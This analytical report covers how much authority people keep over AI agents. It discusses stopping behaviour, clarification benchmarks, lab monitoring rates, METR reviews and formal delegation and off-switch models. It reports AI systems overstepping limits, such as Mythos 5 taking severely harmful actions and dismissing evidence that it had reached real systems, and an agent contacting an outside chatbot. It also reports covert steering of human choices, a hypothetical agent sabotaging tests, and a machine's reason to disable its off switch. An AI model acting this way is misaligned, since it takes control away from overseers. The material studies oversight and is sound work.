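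A model may not keep following an instruction given only once at the start of a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before its next action, but 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model would probably need to be reminded of its duty to stop when it is about to do something new, such as contacting a system that its instructions do not mention.

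Training can make stopping more or less likely. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released another version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version much more usable. Training also penalized the released version for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake. The commercial problem is that an agent that gives up or asks questions is annoying in ordinary use, even though the same habits would have been valuable here.

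Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed. Test prompts should now state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false. Testers should confirm beforehand that each task is solvable. A monitor now also blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the run and alerts a person.

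This outside stop matters because newer models have improved but are still unreliable. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior and the models were right when they concluded that it was not real.

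### When agents ask for help

An agent that lacks information usually only needs to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. This suggests some ability to detect uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask at the wrong moments.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at the AI data company Scale AI. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 software and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without saying how quick a stop had to be. Agents usually had to start working before they could discover these gaps. They could then ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions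 that addressed one of the gaps.

When given all the information, four models completed 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 percent of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they completed only 5 to 39 percent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 percent of the software tasks.

This fall exaggerates how often the models overlooked a gap, because missing one was enough to fail the whole task. An agent that notices each gap independently 60 percent of the time would notice all four in a task only about one time in eight. The share of gaps that the models asked about is a more direct measure, and it was still poor, at 14 to 61 percent in the database tasks and 24 to 36 percent in the software tasks. All four models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

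The benchmark also penalizes agents that ask too much. Its score combines precision, *P*, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, *R*, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of only 8 percent, which gives it a combined score of 14.5 percent. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to improve this score, and it then asked better questions and completed more tasks. The gains carried over between software and database work, so asking well seems to be a skill models can learn.

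*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for operating software systems. The agents asked questions more often when it was unclear which system an instruction referred to, but not consistently more often as the potential damage grew. Trauma surgeons do almost the reverse, stepping in mainly when the patient is in danger. An agent may therefore ask which database to delete but not confirm that the user wants to delete one. The harness also seems to matter. One model asked about three times as often in its developer's own harness as in another, possibly because the first offered an explicit tool for asking the user.

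*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that as agents ask more questions, performance often levels off or declines while the burden on the user grows. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched OpenAI's GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In a small survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

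### Keeping consequential changes in human hands

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which one person, whom they call the operator, kept control of the important changes while coding agents did nearly all the technical work. She used the agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice relied on for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. She had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written the code herself or checked it line by line.

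The operator described each feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. After one agent wrote the code and the project's tests ran, a separate agent reviewed the result without seeing the earlier conversation. The operator then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons the agents would carry over to later sessions.

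Ferris and Bonilla call this "asymmetric delegation" because the operator delegated building and much of the reviewing but kept the authority to make consequential changes. It is a form of standing delegation. She had fewer decisions to make than if she had approved every command, and many concerned things she could judge, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted.

She could not judge everything this way. She could not see whether a backup would work, for example, so she depended on automatic checks that were sometimes misleading. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned results, leaving out the missing ones. For these parts of the platform, much of the real authority lay with the checks,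 although the operator kept formal authority.

She responded by having failures recreated deliberately to see whether the checks would detect them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the checks with four outside security and privacy standards and found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items. This is impressive for someone without formal training, but it does not show that the platform was secure.

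The case cannot show that this arrangement prevents more errors than another would. It covers one operator and one platform, and the evidence is two interviews and six months of records. The operator had helped design the process she described. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

The most disruptive failure came from a monitor that could act without the operator's approval. It mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault, and its repeated attempts at repair disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor had been limited to reporting faults, the same mistake would have produced a false alarm for the operator to investigate.

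## AI research at frontier laboratories: transfers that may not be reversed

The operator of the healthcare platform could try each feature herself before it went live. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, too many for people to check their work that way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they argue that leading AI companies are passing the development of new models to AI in stages, and that by 2027 or 2028 no person may be left in the process. They use "Handoff" only for transfers from people to AI.

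### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide the process into three parts:

- *Work.* Agents write research code, prepare training data and supply the signals that reward a model during training.
- *Review.* Other agents watch for harmful behavior and check the quality of the results.
- *Decisions.* Some set direction, such as which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Others authorize steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model.

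Companies say they have handed over most of the work and are quickly handing over review. People still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps. The report's summary goes further and describes safety assessments and deployment decisions as "increasingly handed off to AI agents". This claim is based on the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic, but that share doesn't support it, because when AI leads a task on the scale Anthropic uses, people still supervise the AI, correct its course and approve the output.

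Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers better evidence that agents are starting to set direction. It describes a project published in April 2026 on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

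Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers. It picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. Its best model in April 2026 made the better suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model the previous November. At moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Another Claude model judged the answers. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so these results support asking a model to comment on a plan more than letting it choose the plan.

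### Where the figures come from

Most of the figures in Apollo's report come from the companies' own publications. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code the company was merging into its codebase. In May, Anthropic had put the share at over 80 percent, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures count lines of code, which Anthropic concedes measures quantity rather than quality. They also don't measure who decided what the code should do.

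Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of research led by AI rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and messages and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how much of the work in each category AI did, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement from level 0, none, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. More than 90 percent of the measured work was at level 3 or above, but none reached level 5.

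Such a large rise in six months is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful. Claude was rating Claude's work, and if many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4.

The third figure is the share of agent transcripts that people review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Because the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most one in a million. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, they infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts are sent for review. Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. The company also has a monitor that checks actions before they happen, which blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August,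 according to IT之家.

These proportions may be less worrying than they sound, because most of the activity is presumably harmless and engineers see some of their own agents' work outside this safety review. It matters much more whether dangerous behavior ends up among the 50 transcripts that people read, and neither company has published a test of that. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that feed it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

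### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

A process can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then for the whole process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours: 80 for the work, 15 for review and 5 for decisions. Suppose also that agents can do each part ten times as fast.

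| Stage | Work | Review | Decisions | Total hours | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100% |
| Agents do the work | 8 | 15 | 5 | 28 | 71% |
| Agents also review | 8 | 1.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 34% |
| Agents also decide | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0% |

Letting agents make the decisions would have shortened the project by less than 5 percent at the start, but shortens it by almost a third once agents do the work and the review. The decisions are no easier or safer to transfer than before, but having people make them now delays the company's project by a larger proportion.

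This has already happened with review at Anthropic. The company reports that human code review became a bottleneck when agents began to produce more code, and that an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. It also estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Pistillo and colleagues cite a company study which found that Anthropic's Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Competition adds to the pressure, because Anthropic expects that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

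The law covers only time, though, and a reviewer who takes a day to reject a flawed experiment may save a week of computing. Computing power can also be the bottleneck. Apollo's report cites an estimate that a company with the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. If experiments are already waiting for chips, removing a day of human deliberation may not bring results any sooner.

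### A tempo that does not fall

On an aircraft carrier, the tempo falls once the aircraft have landed, and authority follows rank again. TCAS announces when a conflict is over, and an incident commander closes roles as a fire dies down. At an AI company, agents take over review because people are too slow, but this speeds up the research and makes people even slower by comparison. There is therefore no obvious moment for people to take the work back.

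Giving engineering tasks to AI agents is closer to standing delegation than to migration. A company can revoke the delegation at any time, but doing so becomes harder the longer it lasts. Engineers who take back a task need to have kept up their own skills, and they also have to understand what the agents have built in the meantime. Anthropic has acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". One of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

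AI research also differs from the earlier cases because the party that receives control helps make its own successor. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with unintended goals influences the training of the next model or sabotages the tests meant to expose the problem. The next model then has similar goals and greater abilities. A company that became suspicious of the first model and replaced it with the second would not regain control.

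The full cycle is hypothetical, but there is evidence that tests can miss this kind of problem. Anthropic researchers trained a model to be misaligned, and standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish it from models in ordinary use.

### Eighteen minutes to notice, 2.5 hours to stop

An incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows that noticing a problem can be much faster than taking back control. One of its agents found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

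Pistillo and colleagues don't explain the delay. The reviewer may have been checking for a false alarm or looking for someone with the authority to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that reviewers should either dismiss a false alarm quickly or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If that limit applied here, OpenAI exceeded it by two hours.

A carrier sailor halts deck operations first, and superiors judge the decision afterwards. A similar rule for AI runs, to pause on a serious alert and then investigate, would have stopped the agent within about 18 minutes. It would also interrupt some harmless runs, but a pause usually only delays the work.

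If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and Anthropic's reviewers kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to review them all. They could surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough. Apollo therefore wants companies to report the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a remedy. A government could take a sudden increase in these delays as a warning that the reviewers were overwhelmed.

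### METR's assessments of Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic let METR, the independent evaluator, check several of its claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

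In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version made them think monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If the risk is low mainly because of what models can't yet do, there will be less reason to think it is low as they improve.

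METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR's staff. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on internal data and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

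The estimate depends partly on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

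Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

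Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through this assessment.

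The access still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

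In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. On November 10 it said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

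METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and did not measure who was making the decisions. But faster research leaves people less time to examine each proposal, and Aghion and Tirole's account predicts that hurried superiors will approve more proposals without checking them.

### Testing whether people still decide

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to disclose which decisions it will reserve for people no matter how capable its agents become. The list might include large training runs, the deployment of a model inside or outside the company, and any weakening of oversight. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not said which ones.

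Such a list protects formal authority but not necessarily real authority. The report therefore suggests mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the responsible people override. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Such a test would avoid the ambiguity of approval records, because the testers would know which proposals should be refused.

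There is some reason to expect poor results. In 86 percent of cases in a recent trial by Anthropic researchers, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor. But that figure means little unless we know how often they would have chosen the same option anyway.

The test would also be hard to run on the most important decisions, because they are rare. If a committee reviewed six real proposals for large training runs a year, adding two false ones would make up a quarter of the total, but two would still be too few to measure its judgment. Reviewers who suspect a test may also examine proposals more carefully than usual. The method seems better suited to more frequent approvals, such as requests to scale up an experiment.

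The other proposed measures would show how much agents can do on their own. Companies would report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people, and how much computing power agents can use without asking permission. They would also identify lines of research in which AI leads every task, since a company-wide average of 26 percent could hide several such lines.

Apollo wants a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to turn these measures into a reporting standard, with outside assessors checking the results. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could benefit from demand for such checks. Even so, the METR redactions support its argument that voluntary arrangements are not enough.

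### Whether people should ever defer to AI

Two leaders of OpenAI described alignment differently in September 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council that it means ensuring that AI systems "reliably remain under human control", reflect human values and help people guide what comes next. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote of getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Neither man was addressing the case where people permanently hand decisions to an AI that reliably does the right thing, but their descriptions diverge there. Such an AI would still be aligned in Pachocki's sense, but not in Altman's.

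Anthropic describes a future in which AI models are aligned enough, and good enough at judging research, to solve safety problems that people have not solved, and perhaps wise enough to halt development if they cannot solve them. The argument for eventually deferring to AI depends on such models being possible. If they are, a human veto might mostly add delay and error.

Anthropic presents this as a possibility, not a recommendation. It also describes the opposite outcome, in which rare faults compound from one model to the next until people lose control, and says people may be unable to tell which is happening. Being able to tell is the hardest condition to meet. A trauma resident earns more authority by showing good judgment to a surgeon who can recognize it, but people may not be able to recognize good judgment in a system that knows much more than they do. In Pachocki's view, "no lab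 has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

OpenAI aims for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. It concedes that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. It also notes that self-improvement could happen "even while people remain involved". A company could therefore automate all the work of research without giving up authority over it.

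Never surrendering human control avoids the need to judge whether an AI deserves control, which is a strong advantage while the tests are so poor. But people can keep the formal right to decide and lose the ability to use it. OpenAI itself warns of humans "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand", and Altman told the Security Council that AI could move too fast for people to follow or intervene. A permanent human veto is therefore worth little unless research stays slow and simple enough for people to understand what they are approving.

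Others want to slow AI development so that people have time to work this out. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement about pacing development. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that stopping alone would mainly change which company leads.

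The bottleneck mechanism supports that argument, since a company that keeps slow human steps falls behind one that removes them. The argument is also convenient for a company that was speeding up when its chief executive made the appeal. Slowing the growth of capabilities would not by itself keep people in charge of decisions, because a company could train new models less often and still let agents approve more of the work. But any company could publish a list of decisions reserved for people, and test whether people actually make them, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

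## Formal models of when the better-informed party should decide

Whether people should keep a decision or hand it to an AI depends on how much more the AI knows, how far its aims differ from theirs, and how reliably they would catch its mistakes. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models that quantify these factors. The models leave out most of what makes a cockpit or a flight deck difficult, but their break-even points help show which facts matter most.

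### Delegating to a biased expert

A superior who knows less than a subordinate can ask for advice or hand over the decision. Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that handing it over is better as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large compared with the superior's uncertainty.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the simplest case, which fits the waterworks. Suppose the supervisor has to set the speed of a pump. The right speed tonight, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, although the pump can run much faster than 1. The technician knows *x*, but the supervisor doesn't. The harm from a wrong speed is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. The technician is paid a bonus for the volume of water he pumps, so he would always choose *x* + *b*, where *b* is his bias.

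If she lets him decide, the pump always runs too fast by *b*, which gives a loss of *b*². If she decides alone, her best choice is the middle speed, 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating therefore gives a smaller loss when *b* is below about 0.29.

She could also ask him for the right speed and then set it herself. But she knows he would overstate the number if he expected her to believe it. With a bias of 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether *x* is below or above 0.3. She then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When *x* is exactly 0.3, he would like a speed of 0.4, halfway between her two choices, so he gains nothing by misreporting whether *x* is below or above 0.3. Once his bias reaches 0.25, she can't believe anything he says.

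| Arrangement | Average cost, bias 0.1 | Average cost, bias 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| She asks for advice, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The technician decides | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| He decides, but below a speed limit | 0.009 | 0.075 |

With the smaller bias, her loss is three times as large when she asks for advice as when she lets him decide. His advice leaves out most of what he knows, while delegation uses all of it and adds a small, constant error. With the larger bias, she does slightly better by letting him choose any speed up to 0.6 than by choosing the speed herself, but she should not let him choose without a limit. An incident commander limits a chemical specialist in much the same way.

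Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because subordinates censor themselves, as Aghion and Tirole described, so the superior learns less from each proposal. The result weighs against giving humans a veto over everything an AI does, but it depends on the superior knowing how biased the subordinate is.

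Ottaviani's model of financial advice also includes clients who follow advice literally, which amounts to delegation. Suppose half of an adviser's clients do this, the other half discount what he tells them, and he can't tell them apart. He then exaggerates by twice his bias. The skeptical clients subtract the exaggeration, but the trusting ones lose four times as much as they would have if every client had been trusting. An AI with aims of its own would have a similar reason to exaggerate if some of its reviewers examined its proposals and others approved everything.

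### When nobody knows how biased the expert is

Now suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the technician's bias is only 0.05, and a 5 percent chance that it is 1.5. Delegation costs the average of the squared biases:

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 1.5² ≈ 0.115

This is more than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone, even though the technician is almost certainly trustworthy. If she used his average bias, about 0.12, she would wrongly choose to delegate, because its square is only 0.015. Almost all of the expected loss from delegating comes from the unlikely case that he is untrustworthy. If the chance of that were about 3.6 percent, delegating and deciding alone would have the same expected loss.

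A speed limit reverses the result again. If she forbids speeds above 0.95, the badly biased technician always runs the pump at 0.95, and the expected loss from delegation falls from 0.115 to about 0.017. The limit is very effective here because the most harmful speeds are also the most unusual. It would help much less if the technician could do the same harm at an ordinary speed. That case seems more worrying for AI research, where a sabotaged safety test may look like any other test.

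These calculations require the supervisor to know the odds. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. In its model, the supervisor knows the range in which the right action lies but not how likely each value is, and she wants to minimize her largest expected loss. The best rule always allows one default action, always forbids a band just above it, and usually lets the expert choose freely within some higher range. An expert with an upward bias would always like to go a little higher. Because the band rules out small increases, he will leave the default only when the situation calls for something much higher.

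The limits of the higher range are partly random, which spreads the risk. With a bias of 0.5, a superior who always gives the expert full freedom could lose 0.25, and so could one who always chooses the middle. If she imposes a speed of 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise lets him choose any speed from 0.5 to 1, she can expect to lose no more than about 0.19 in any situation. The optimal rule lowers that maximum to about 0.17.

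Work by He and colleagues shows that a superior who knows only an upper limit on the expert's bias should act as if the bias were equal to that limit. As the limit approaches 1, this rule becomes no better than ignoring the expert and choosing the middle. She therefore needs good evidence that the bias can't be large, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that such evidence is still weak for frontier AI.

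People do not follow these models closely. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, had managers choose among three projects when only a worker could see which of four situations applied. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Under the experiment's payoffs, a manager who delegates should let the worker choose freely if the chance of conflict is below 30 percent, exclude the worker's favorite project if the chance is between 30 and about 48 percent, and leave the worker no choice if it is higher.

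Managers who delegated did set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated at all, and many kept the decision and relied on what workers told them. Relying on workers' reports turned out better than the simplest version of the theory predicted, because workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's. They distorted it when interests conflicted, which is when a manager most needs the truth. A long record of honest advice would therefore be weak evidence of how an adviser behaves in the rare situation where its interests conflict with those of the person it advises.

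### The off-switch game

In Dessein's model, a person decides whether to defer to an expert. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied the reverse case in *The Off-Switch Game*, asking when a machine should defer to a person. They were studying corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. The machine in their model instead tries to do what its user wants. The user knows what that is, but the machine is unsure.

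The machine can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose its estimate is a 90 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50.

- *Acting at once* is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average.
- *Switching itself off* is worth 0.
- *Waiting for a perfect overseer* is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she allows every good action and stops every bad one.

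The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the overseer is rational and the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The decision to press the switch has to depend on what the action is worth, because a shutdown caused by lightning, for example, would give the machine no information about the action and so no reason to wait for one.

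Real overseers make mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 14*e*. Deferring to her is the better choice as long as *e* is below about 0.36, so even an overseer who is wrong a third of the time is worth having when a bad action does five times as much harm as a good one does good.

But the two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. Suppose an overseer rejects 3 percent of good actions and misses 86.4 percent of bad ones, roughly the rates among users and testers of Claude Code. Waiting is then worth 0.97 × 9 − 0.864 × 5, or about 4.4. Acting at once is worth 4, so even a small loss from delay would cancel the advantage of waiting. If the same overseer rejected more than about 8 percent of good actions, the machine would do better to ignore her. Anthropic's automatic check rejects 0.4 percent of good actions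 and misses 11 percent of bad ones, and at those rates waiting would be worth about 8.4.

These rates come from different groups and tasks, so the comparison is rough. It still shows that a person's formal right to refuse may add very little, even in a model where the machine respects every refusal.

The original paper assumed that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In this general case, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

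### Why a surer machine has less reason to defer

Suppose the machine lowers its estimate of the chance of harm from 10 percent to 1 percent. Oversight is then less likely to prevent harm and more likely to block a good action. If the overseer is as likely to stop a good action as to allow a bad one, the machine should defer only when that error rate is below about 5 percent, compared with 36 percent before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, a machine that is certain of an action's value should defer only to an overseer who never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's goal of driving there safely is certain, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

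In this model, a machine is right to ignore a worse judge if its confidence is justified, but it behaves the same way when its confidence is unjustified. Suppose the true chance of harm is still 10 percent and the overseer errs 20 percent of the time. Waiting for the overseer would be worth 6.2 on average, but a machine that puts the chance of harm at 1 percent acts at once and gets an average of 4. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it explained away the evidence that it had reached real systems.

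An AI that learns more about what people want will have less reason to consult them, so its uncertainty becomes a weaker basis for human control over time. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. A machine might also be able to learn what people want from a source other than the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could then have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

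Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A company selling an agent for complicated work would therefore have a commercial reason to reduce the agent's doubt. Anthropic did something like this when it penalized Mythos 5 for unnecessary questions.

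Another approach is to make a machine accept shutdown however confident it is. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on this had at best produced a machine that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The carrier sailor's duty to halt the deck avoids the problem because nobody has to weigh the sailor's judgment against their own. Pilots must likewise follow TCAS even when they feel sure that the controller is right.

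### The cost of waiting for an answer

In the off-switch game the overseer replies at once, but in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) had to deal with people who didn't. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. A Friday often lacked information about whether its user would make a meeting. The user knew, but might be away from the keyboard.

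The first version learned from examples when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then told it to decide for itself after five minutes without a reply, and this caused new trouble:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Another reached the five-minute limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
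- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover, with or without a time limit, was too rigid. They proposed a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to buy time, asking again, and finally deciding. The expected value of a strategy is:

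expected value = ∫ *P*(*t*) × (*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *EQ*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and *W*(*t*) is the penalty for waiting until then. The integral averages over all possible decision times. Postponing a meeting reduces later waiting penalties but carries a penalty of its own.

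Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting lowers the value of the user's decision by 0.2. Users at their desks took about five minutes to reply on average, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and Friday should ask. Users reached on a handheld device took about an hour, so asking is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and Friday should decide immediately.

Friday should take back control when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions. If the loss is the same every minute and the user is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, this comparison never changes, so if the user was worth asking, Friday should wait indefinitely. A fixed time limit makes sense only if something changes. For example, once the meeting starts and people are waiting, the loss might rise to 2 a minute. Waiting five more minutes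 would then lose 10 to gain 4, so Friday should decide.

Postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who almost never replies won't use the extra time and one who replies quickly doesn't need it. The best strategy depends on the circumstances, so the later version of Friday recalculated it as they changed. Its developers, who were also its users, report that it made thousands of sensible decisions over several months. They also let users forbid particular actions, because some users wanted to be certain that Friday would ask them.

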